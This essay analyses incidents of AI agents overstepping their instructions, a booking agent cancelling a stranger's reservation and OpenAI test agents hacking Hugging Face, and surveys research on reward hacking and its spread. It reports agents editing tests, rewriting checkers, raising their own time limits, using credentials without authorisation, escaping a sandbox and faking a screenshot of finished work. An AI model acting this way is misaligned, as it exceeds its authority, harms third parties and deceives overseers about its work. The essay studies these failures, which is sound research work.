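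Nothing in Bird's account shows that the agent ranked its options by places gained. The table of methods treats his request as a score, but its numbers are invented. The little evidence there is suggests that the agent wasn't maximising places. If it had been, it would have cancelled all three bookings ahead of him. Instead it cancelled one, called it a test and told him about it. A single event with a single witness can't settle the matter, but this case doesn't look much like the boat. The mathematics of hackable proxies shows what would go wrong if an agent maximised a user's place in a queue, not whether this agent was maximising anything.

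The agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to the boat, since each task in their test had a definite hidden answer that counted as success. But OpenAI was measuring the models in July, not training them. The agents could pursue a good test result, but the result did not change their behaviour as they went along.

Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on human writing show the same failure, despite having some of the common sense that earlier programs lacked. Most of their examples still involve a score. In one, researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to help train a program to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the game NetHack. The program was recorded as succeeding in 40 per cent of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. But it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, until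 a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance and the game's checking software recorded a success. The example illustrates how more capable systems find stranger exploits, but the mechanism is the same as in the boat example, because the program had learned the trick from reward.

*AI Finds A Way* also describes a case closer to the gym one, involving a system called the AI Scientist. Researchers, including some who worked on the paper, built it in 2024 from general-purpose language models to carry out machine learning research projects. They gave it two hours to run each experiment. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Like Bird's agent, it was working from instructions and removed an obstacle that its users had expected it to respect. The researchers say it did this kind of thing only occasionally,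 and the limit it changed was one they had set themselves. Still, at least two years before the gym case, a language model was getting around limits without a game score to drive it.

In both the boat and the gym agent cases, people clearly left part of their purpose unstated, and the system pursued the stated part at the expense of the rest. Wiener wrote of incomplete communication between two parties who are foreign to each other, which covers goals given as a sentence as well as goals given as a score. It also covers a builder who knocks down the wrong wall because the client's drawing was vague. Because the description is so broad, the fact that it fits both cases is little evidence that the repair that worked for one will work for the other.

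The argument that the two failures also share a mechanism depends on a further premise about the model's past. Developers had trained the model with rewards long before Bird sent his message. Those rewards may have favoured finishing a task in any way the scorer failed to catch. Or a correct reward may have taught the model a goal that misfires in new settings, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If either happened, the agent may have had the habit before it dealt with the gym. The comparison with the boat would then apply to the model's training, and Bird's request would only have revealed the result.

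The boat's trainers could change the score or move the targets and train again, but Bird could only write a more careful message. An instruction about other people's bookings might have saved the stranger's place, but he would have needed a different one for the next website, and would have had to think of it before the agent found the loophole.

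## The argument that the agent only did what it was told

If Bird's wording was at fault, his agent may not have been. Several experts who commented on the July attack took a similar view of OpenAI's agents, saying that they did the job they were given. The full argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. People gave the system a goal.
2. What it did follows from that goal and from the way people built it and set it up.
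3. It has no aims of its own.
4. So the failure belongs to the people who built and ran it.
5. So nothing new has appeared.

Few people defend all five lines, and those who come closest rest their case on different ones.

### Obedient, erratic or badly supervised

Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked, so it had "not gone rogue". "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he said. But he thought letting it reach a live system was "probably slightly reckless".

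In July Cal Newport wrote that the language model had come up with a "quirky (but rational)" plan, which the harness then tried to carry out. In a later essay he explains why such plans go wrong. A language model produces plausible text, and a plausible plan may still be one that no sensible person would approve. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server would never steal the answers instead, because the engineer would understand that the point was to assess the server. For a language model, stealing the answers may be as plausible a continuation as any other. Newport compares OpenAI to someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog. He knows that companies train their models further to discourage bad output, but he thinks the method is too crude to instil human norms.

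*Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests, blames OpenAI's decisions to turn off the models' safety mechanisms, give them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and leave access open through the service that fetched software packages. Salvaggio overstates the first, since OpenAI has acknowledged removing only some of the usual protections. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, does suspect that some of the models had no alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend.

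Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, used to work on safety engineering for OpenAI. She said in an interview, which the institute summarises, that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. She thinks calling the models rogue lets OpenAI escape responsibility while advertising its products as unstoppable. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, a post by the blogger Zvi, reports that she has also called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and pointed out that a sandbox connected to a package service was never truly sealed. An unnamed OpenAI employee quoted in the same post said the company always tries to patch the gaps but can't patch everything "a creative AI can do". If that is right, the basic practice that would have worked was cutting the sandbox's connection altogether.

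These accounts agree about who is responsible but disagree about whether the agent did what it was told. Woodward describes a system that carried out its assignment, while Newport describes one that can't be relied on to do so. The journalist Marie Boran (2026) sides with Newport in her title, *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions*. Commentators can blame the instructions or the agent's failure to follow them, but one act can't both obey the instructions and violate them.

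### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI gave its agents a narrower goal than "find the flag". Newport notes that most ExploitGym challenges come with a suggested vulnerability. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes David Spies, who examined the test and concluded that it measures whether an AI can turn that vulnerability into a working attack. Because the software may contain other vulnerabilities, the test's designers used a language model to judge afterwards whether each solution was the intended one. Spies thinks this is poor design. Scott Alexander adds that an agent that finds two ways in may have to guess which one will count.

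Alexander's view of the instructions changed between his two posts. In the first, on Astral Codex Ten, he assumed that nothing in them ruled out hacking another company, and conceded that "in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told". In the second, he answers "a clear no", because ExploitGym's instructions were to use the intended method. The second answer is better supported if OpenAI used the test's standard instructions. It also counts against comparing the agent to an over-literal genie, since an agent that kept strictly to the wording would have worked on the flaw it was given.

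Newport replies that these systems exist to get round restrictions. ExploitGym reports that agents "frequently achieved code execution through a vulnerability other than the one we provided", which he takes as a sign of how unpredictable language models are. But those agents still reached the result after departing from the suggested method, which is at least as much what one would expect from systems that pursue results. The quotation covers only successes, so we can't tell from it how many departures failed. Finding another vulnerability in the target is also different from attacking someone else, because the first is an unexpected way of doing the task and the second is outside the task.

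Marius Hobbhahn replied to Woodward that hacking another company was plainly not an accepted way to do the task. That reply doesn't depend on the task's exact wording, because anyone setting such a test takes that limit for granted. Woodward concedes most of the point when he uses the word "cheat", since a student who cheats has not done what the examiner asked.

The independent investigation makes it even harder to describe the attack as obedience. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that they found the agents broke in to learn about a check on their answers, one that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it cut nothing important to their conclusions. Hugging Face had earlier inferred that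 the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat" on the test, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. On either account, the agents were trying to get a solution accepted, while their assignment was to exploit a given piece of software.

### Obeying an instruction and achieving an outcome

The phrase "it did what it was told" conflates following an instruction with achieving the outcome the instruction mentions. The two usually coincide, but following an instruction includes keeping to its prohibitions and to the limits that the person giving it takes for granted. If a manager wants a signed contract by Friday and a clerk forges the signature, the clerk has produced something that looks like the outcome, but nobody would say he did what he was told.

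If no permitted action will produce the result, a system optimised for compliance would report that it had failed or ask what to do. A system optimised for the outcome would look for another way, and would follow a prohibition only to the extent that breaking it made success less likely.

ExploitGym happened to contain many tasks of this kind. Tasks that no model had solved made up about 22 per cent of the test but, according to Cybernetic Forests, 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were making progress had less reason to ask for help, so some imbalance was likely in any case. But the trouble was concentrated in tasks where the assigned method didn't work. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue."

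Salvaggio would answer that OpenAI gave these agents no way to quit. That is a fair criticism of the test, and adding one might have prevented much of the trouble. But even without one, an agent could have kept trying the permitted target until its time ran out.

His three decisions also can't explain similar conduct in ordinary work. Zvi quotes a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's behaviour and risks. A user had asked the model to keep a data-processing pipeline running. When a job on a remote machine could not read its files, the model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied what it found to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised any of this. The assignment was not a hacking test, and nothing suggests that it was impossible.

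OpenAI found that Sol took actions at the third level of OpenAI's severity scale more often than its predecessor did, although it described the absolute rates of cheating and similar behaviour as low. It suspected that greater persistence was part of the reason, and observed stronger effects when the standing instructions emphasised persistence. This gives some support to the argument that the agent only did what it was told, since what people tell a model affects how far it goes, but an instruction to persist doesn't include permission to use somebody's credentials.

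The gym case is less clear. An assistant acting within Bird's authority could have described the gap in the booking system and left it alone. The agent may have been trying to get him a better place, or to answer his question accurately by testing the answer in the most direct way. Either way, it crossed a limit he would have taken for granted, so it did not comply.

The premise that the conduct follows from the goal and the way people built the system can therefore mean two things. If "the goal" means the instructions, with their ordinary limits, the premise is false of the July attack, and probably of the gym too. If it also includes everything training did to the model, the premise is very likely true. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone explicitly trains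 them not to. Alexander similarly concludes that "the whole problem" is that the AI did what its training and incentives encouraged.

The broader reading isn't reassuring, because it would be true of any AI system, including a disastrous one. The paperclip maximiser was also "only doing what it was told", Alexander writes, and "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" People who worry about misalignment have long expected a system that pursues its assigned goal too well, so the fact that the July agents had an assigned goal isn't evidence that they were aligned.

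### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a computer security paper, describes how a program can do damage while serving its user. Its example is an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it should store notes for finding errors. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

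One customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the notes. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills. Norm Hardy finds no fault in the part of the compiler that wrote the notes, which had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The trouble was that the compiler served "two masters", with one set of permissions from the customer and another from Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which set to use.

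His remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the file where it was to write the notes. Without one for the billing file, the customer could not have made the compiler write there.

LLM agents can fail in much the same way. Boran describes *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands. In a shared chat channel, one agent recognised an impostor by checking the account's permanent ID. The impostor then opened a private channel, where the agent trusted the display name and obeyed orders to shut down systems and delete its own configuration files. The agent did what it was told, but it used its owner's authority for a stranger. The match with Hardy's compiler isn't perfect, since nobody deceived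 the compiler about who was using it.

The gym agent doesn't fit the pattern. It took its request from Bird, who was entitled to instruct it, and no outsider tricked it. Unlike Tymshare's customer, who named the billing file, Bird didn't name the other member's reservation. The agent picked it and sent the cancellation itself. As far as anyone knows, the agent had only Bird's access to the gym's system, so it had no second set of permissions to confuse with his.

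The booking server is a closer match for the deputy. It had authority over every reservation and used it to cancel one for someone who had no right to do so. The agent was in the position of the customer who typed the name of the billing file. Even this comparison is loose, because Tymshare's operating system checked a permission and accepted the wrong one, while the gym's server apparently made no check on cancellations. The package service was in a similar position to the booking server in July, when the agents exploited a flaw in it to send their traffic to the internet.

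In both incidents, the agent caused ordinary software to misuse its authority. Hardy's paper supports the view that careless engineering was to blame, but not the view that the agent was a passive instrument. With his remedy in place, the agent would still have tried to cancel the stranger's reservation, but it would have failed.

### Aims, and the meanings of "rogue"

Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, told Live Science, "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent." In the same article, Oliver Buckley compared the attack to asking a dog to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. If the nearest ball is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue.

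If "aims of its own" means a project unrelated to the task, the evidence from July supports the view that the agents had none. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, was puzzled when he first read the logs, because the intruder was looking only at cybersecurity datasets. He told the Wall Street Journal that human attackers want "something they could sell". Looking only at those datasets makes sense if the agents were trying to do well on OpenAI's test.

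But a system can also have tendencies that nobody asked for or wanted. Alexander mentions that an earlier model, GPT-5.1, would silently use a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5 per cent of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. This habit was harmless and served no hidden plan, but users hadn't requested it and the developers hadn't intended it. The premise that the system has no aims of its own is false if "aims" includes such tendencies, and compatible with misalignment if it doesn't.

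Rich Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, accepts more of the deflationary argument than most of its proponents do. Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes that the model did "precisely what we asked it to do" and developed no goals of its own. He still calls the attack "a textbook alignment failure". He overstates how closely the model followed OpenAI's request, but his two claims are consistent, because a model can be misaligned without malice or a secret agenda. Hulme also wants more work on alignment, despite his doubts about machine intent.

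Samuel Hammond counts an AI as rogue only if it has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that standard, the July agents merely misbehaved. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), applies the term more broadly. It calls the attack an early example of an AI that has "gone rogue" because the agents reached outside networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It also points out that the models' weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut the models down.

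| Meaning of "rogue" | The July agents | The gym agent, on Bird's account |
|---|---|---|
| Acts far outside what the people in charge intended | Yes | Yes, in cancelling the reservation |
| Enters outside systems without human knowledge or approval | Yes | In part: Bird sent it to the gym's system but did not approve the cancellation |
| Has hostile aims or a separate agenda | No evidence | No evidence |
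| Has left its owner's computers and evades human control | No | No: it told Bird what it had done |

The last answer for the July agents is less certain than the others, at least on evading control. They got out of their sandbox, which was a form of human control. Reuters also reported that an agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Reuters could not establish whether either incident was linked to the July attack. Zvi, who is harshly critical of OpenAI throughout, doesn't think the model worked hard to hide from the company, and writes that "OpenAI just didn't look."

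The agents therefore did not go rogue in Hammond's sense. This does not show that they stayed within their instructions, because an AI can misbehave badly without leaving its owner's machines.

### From human blame to "nothing new"

There is strong support for the conclusion that the people who built and ran the system are responsible for the failure, including from people who reject the rest of the argument. Hammond called OpenAI's conduct "unbelievably negligent" because the company could have monitored everything the model did. The Financial Times reported that, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, people had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

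Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that AI companies are responsible for what their models do. He also says that the most advanced models are not fully under their makers' control, and that the July attack demonstrates both points. Human blame doesn't by itself show that the failure is nothing new, because people can be to blame for a kind of failure they don't yet understand. A drug company that skips its safety trials, for example, is to blame for the harm that follows, even if no doctor has seen the side effect before.

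Khlaaf's concern about excuses is reasonable, since a company may well prefer to blame an unstoppable machine than admit it left a test unwatched. But recognising that agents tend to pursue results past their limits needn't excuse anyone. A company that knows its agents tend to do this and still runs them for days without supervision is more to blame than one that has no reason to suspect it.

Newport's account counts against the claim that nothing new has appeared. He contrasts language-model agents with Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. None of these has gone rogue, he writes, because they make and evaluate plans differently. If he is right, the problem is specific to one recent way of building AI, which would be a reason to call it new. But his comparison is weak. AlphaFold has no means of breaking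 into a server, so its good record is little evidence of how it would behave if it had. The boat that circled its lagoon in 2016 is also evidence against his view, because it contained no language model.

Three parts of the argument are correct, though one needs qualifying: people gave the agents a goal, people are responsible for the result, and nobody has found evidence of a separate agenda. But the agents' conduct did not follow from their instructions, and the three correct parts don't show that the failure is nothing new. Whether it is new depends on how a model trained to be helpful comes to put the result ahead of the limits.

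## How training for success produces shortcuts

Developers usually build an assistant like Bird's in three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. That text includes programming manuals, forum posts about undocumented API messages and accounts of break-ins, so the model learns many methods, both permitted and forbidden. But pretraining alone doesn't teach it to carry out a user's task. Given a message about a full Pilates class, it may continue with another complaint about the gym as readily as with an attempt to book.

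In the second stage, developers make the model helpful by training it further on examples of good replies. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, then rate its answers, and developers adjust it towards the kind that rates well. After this, the model treats a message as a request. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, points out that the ratings are already a proxy for helpful conduct. Someone who likes a reply may not know how the model produced it.

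The third stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which developers set tasks whose results a program can check. A mathematics problem has a known answer, a repaired program passes its tests, and a hacking exercise has a flag to find. The program checks only the result, and if the result is right, training reinforces everything the model did to reach it. For example, an agent that can't open a file it needs gets no reward for stopping and reporting the problem, but it is rewarded if it finds another copy of the file, or another account that can open it, and then produces the right result. Over many thousands of tasks, this strengthens persistence, which is most of what people want from an agent, but it also strengthens kinds of persistence that nobody would have approved.

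### How a passing test can reward a cheat

An invented case shows how quickly this can happen. A developer trains a model to repair faulty programs and gives it one point whenever a program passes its tests. The model is able to edit the tests as well as the program. At first it attempts an honest repair 98 times in 100, and a fifth of those repairs work. The other two times it rewrites the test so that anything passes, which never fails. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that after each round of training a method's share of the attempts becomes equal to its share of the points in the round before. Then

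new odds of tampering = old odds × (success rate of tampering ÷ success rate of repair).

Tampering succeeds five times as often as repair, so its odds grow fivefold in every round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that tamper | Attempts that pass | Genuine repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 34% | 47% | 13% |
| 3 | 72% | 77% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 94% | 1% |

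A developer who watched only the pass rate would think that training was going very well. Real training procedures are more complicated, but like this one, they have no rule that distinguishes legitimate methods from illegitimate ones. Tampering would not spread in three cases. If honest repairs always worked, tampering would have no advantage and would stay at 2 per cent. If the developer locked the tests, tampering would earn no reward and would disappear. If the model never tampered, training would have no tampering to strengthen.

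*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) built a real version of this with a number puzzle. The player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). The model receives one file containing the puzzle, with a blank for the answer, and another containing the program that checks it. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the checker to approve everything. Training rewarded the model for passing the check. The researchers separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle, but did not use that information in training.

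Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then prepared the others in a common way, by first training them on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and its cheats passed too. These made up about 1.2 per cent of the set, or fewer than 200 examples. After reinforcement learning, two of the prepared models cheated on more than 96 per cent of puzzles, although another, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated at all.

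The examples also influenced how the models cheated. One of the prepared models almost always rewrote the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target instead. These were small models in a very simple setting, but the experiment shows that a faulty reward alone doesn't produce cheating. The model must also have some tendency to try the cheat, and it can acquire that tendency from another company's model.

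Developers meet the same problem at full scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that agents tended towards reward hacking in early experiments. When asked to repair existing software, they would look for the repair that its developers had already published. One agent installed a later version of the program it was supposed to fix and read the answer there. Xiaomi's team set a separate "hack agent" to search the training tasks for leaks, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. This is sensible, but it only removes the leaks that the hack agent could find.

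### Three places where the fault may lie

In all these cases the reward was faulty because it reinforced something the developers didn't want. An agent with an ordinary request might end up cancelling a stranger's booking in two other ways.

One way training produces shortcuts is goal misgeneralisation, where the model learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. For example, developers might train a booking agent on practice websites where the server blocks every action the rules forbid, using a scorer that never rewards bad conduct. An agent that respected other members' bookings would earn the same rewards as one that did whatever the server accepted. No scorer could tell them apart, because they would behave identically on every practice site. Their behaviour would first differ on a server that was missing one of those checks.

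Rogero gives a similar example from medicine. Researchers trained models to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, but the models learned to pick out scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but if the diagnoses in the training data were right, goal misgeneralisation describes it better, because the models had learned to use a clue that worked in training and was useless elsewhere.

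The fault could also lie in the request. "Move me to the top of the list" could come from the gym's manager, who is entitled to rearrange bookings. Even a well-trained agent can get this wrong if it doesn't know who is asking or what that person is allowed to do. Earlier training could not have supplied that information, because it is specific to this gym and this user.

These possibilities have different implications, so investigators could in principle tell them apart in the gym case. They would need the records of the model's training and a copy of the booking system where they could repeat Bird's request a few hundred times with variations.

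| Where the fault lies | What the training records would contain | What repeated trials would show |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty reward | Attempts that earned points by overriding limits or other people's data | Overreach on many kinds of task, which declines if developers retrain the model without those attempts |
| A goal misgeneralised from a sound reward | Few or no such attempts, and practice servers that enforced their own rules | Good conduct where the server enforces the rules, overreach where it doesn't |
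| A request that leaves its limits unsaid | Nothing relevant | No cancellations once the request mentions other members; careful people with only Bird's words and login make the same mistake |

The trials alone would not be enough to identify the cause, because a clearer request might stop the cancellations even if training had given the agent a bad habit. If it did, that would be evidence that clearer requests help, but only weak evidence that the original wording caused the problem. That is why the last row includes the comparison with careful people. If they would have left the stranger's booking alone without being told, the original request was adequate for a competent listener.

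Only Anthropic could examine the training, though anyone with OpenClaw and a mock booking site could run the trials. After the July attack, METR called for independent researchers to determine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misconduct, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and ideally remove parts of that data to see what changes.

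Bird's account fits all three explanations, and the agent's apology to Bird doesn't help much in choosing between them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models that had tried to cheat in the institute's tests did not consistently acknowledge it when asked. Few people given the same request would have tested the gap on a stranger's reservation, which counts against blaming the request alone.

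More is known about the July attack, which OpenAI blames mainly on reward hacking. Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for about two months while the company trained them, and concludes that this reinforced their tendency to work together to find exploits. That would be true if the attempts that used the exploits scored better. They probably did, since the agents were passing useful messages to one another, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

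### What an instruction changes

If the only fault were an unsaid limit, stating the limit would cure it. Several experiments have tried this, with very different results.

METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It had given models such as OpenAI's o3 long programming tasks with an automatic score, and some of them had attacked the scoring. In one case, which later researchers often cite, a model altered the clock function that the scorer used, so that its program appeared to run fast. METR then tried adding a sentence to the instructions. Rogero reproduces the results:

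| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Request to keep to the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| Request not to cheat | 80% |
| Request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Explanation that the work will support Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests that each wording was tried only a few times, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. But none of the additions came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports a similar result from separate experiments, in which o3 cheated by far the most of the five models tested, often after being told not to.

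It can be hard to decide whether a clever solution is cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two standard benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if the description says that a function should turn 2 into 4, the altered test requires 5. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected result, and in the "conflicting" version they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the agents to follow the description and never to modify the tests, so any agent that passed must have broken its instructions.

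OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions of self-contained puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Sometimes the agents edited the test, but they also used more inventive methods. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Another model counted how often the test called its function and gave a different answer the second time.

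The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting versions when it was told only to implement the function and pass all the tests. That fell to 1 per cent when it was told to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. With the same strict wording, o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. Strict wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66 per cent with a looser wording to 54 per cent.

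Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the agents end a task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54 to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's dropped much less. The GPT-5 result supports Salvaggio's complaint that OpenAI gave its July agents no way to quit.

Unstated limits don't easily explain these results. Even the loosest prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, and the Claude models in the study cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by modifying them. Desperation doesn't fully explain the cheating either. Agents that could submit repeatedly after failing cheated somewhat more, 38 per cent against 33 on average, but they cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it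 can cheat.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, September 2026) reported much better results from an instruction. The researchers tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 300 repair tasks from real public projects. Somebody has already fixed each of these faults, so a web search can often find the answer. The researchers counted it as a shortcut if a model tried to look up the fix online, recover it from the project's stored history, or write it down from memory. The same three models then judged the runs by reading the logs, including their own, and voting on each run.

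With the standard instructions and network access, the agents attempted a shortcut in between 60.7 and 90.1 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Cutting off the network barely changed this, since the agents turned to local files and memory instead, although they succeeded much less often. When the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents to produce an original solution and listing what they must not consult, attempts fell to between 9.4 and 14.2 per cent. The highest-scoring model's success rate with network access fell from 89.6 to 76.9 per cent, so some of its earlier successes had come from finding answers rather than working them out. On a second benchmark, DeepSWE, attempts also fell steeply, but performance stayed roughly the same.

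The first figures are less alarming than they sound, because the standard instructions did not forbid looking for an existing fix, and a human engineer would be foolish not to look for one. Much of this "cheating" was therefore a reasonable reading of the request, and it's unsurprising that stating the limits worked. In the added paragraph, the researchers also warned that they would discard any solution that relied on outside help. An agent aiming only to get its solution accepted would have obeyed too, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents followed the rule for its own sake.

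The fall may be a little smaller than it looks. Two of the researchers checked 400 runs of one model by hand and agreed with the automatic judges in 87.8 per cent of them about whether the model had made an attempt. But among runs with the added paragraph and network access, the researchers found attempts in 33 out of 100, while the judges found 21. The researchers had favoured tasks on which the judges' verdicts varied, so those numbers don't apply to the whole benchmark, but the judges seem to have missed some of the subtler attempts.

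The studies' findings are more consistent than their numbers suggest. An instruction works well when it describes the particular shortcut and says what to do instead. It works badly when it only asks the agent not to cheat and leaves it to work out what counts as cheating. Bird would have needed the first kind, but he couldn't have written it because he didn't know the gap in the software existed. Even specific wording doesn't always work, as GPT-5's 54 per cent shows, and any cheating that continues after a clear prohibition must have a cause other than the request.

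### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by editing tests, can start to misbehave in other ways. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with known loopholes. According to Rogero and later researchers, models that learned to exploit the loopholes also became more likely to deceive, disrupt the systems monitoring them and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded any of this. Further training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Good behavior in chat is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will behave well when it is using a browser and someone's account.

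Surprisingly, when the researchers told a model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that only cheating could earn the reward, and told the model about the available cheats. They then placed it in invented situations outside programming. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

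Models that had learned to cheat did markedly worse in these situations than models trained on a repaired version of the same problems. The researchers trained another group with instructions that permitted cheating, such as "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

Permission doesn't always work, however. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. They also tried to instil the same idea in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but this approval was a poor guide to how it would behave after further training. Once it had learned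 to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour that they were meant to break.

Training also selected for whatever scored well in older systems, but how a language model generalises from its rewards depends on the meaning of its instructions too. In the permission experiments, two groups of models were rewarded for the same cheats but developed different dispositions, because a sentence giving permission changed what the cheating meant. The boat that circled its lagoon learned from its score alone, and telling it that circling was allowed could have changed nothing, because it could not process language.

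A faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal can also be hard to separate. The reward was faulty because it encouraged cheating, but training never rewarded blackmail, so the model must have generalised from one to the other. Repairing the reward would have prevented both faults.

### From tests to everyday requests

Experiments that deliberately train a model to cheat prove that the mechanism exists, but they can't show how far it has shaped the assistants that companies sell. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who tested what o3 did when a user's wishes conflicted with what it had been led to believe the grader wanted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its training progressed. One would expect this if training for success teaches a model to prioritise whatever decides success.

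For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that on the longest tasks, which take people more than eight hours, at least 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed involved hacking the test or other cheating. This rate covers only apparent successes on very hard tasks, so it doesn't mean that agents cheat on 16 per cent of what people ask them to do.

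METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their assignments or deceived the people in charge. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one agent that wrote an exploit that erased itself after running, and another that faked a screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished the job. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. This pattern fits a disposition to succeed at the task at hand much better than it fits a hidden agenda.

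METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the report without public notice before approving the release of its information. It also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important to its conclusions. The report's 44 incidents came from public documents, company reports and METR's own tests, so they show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

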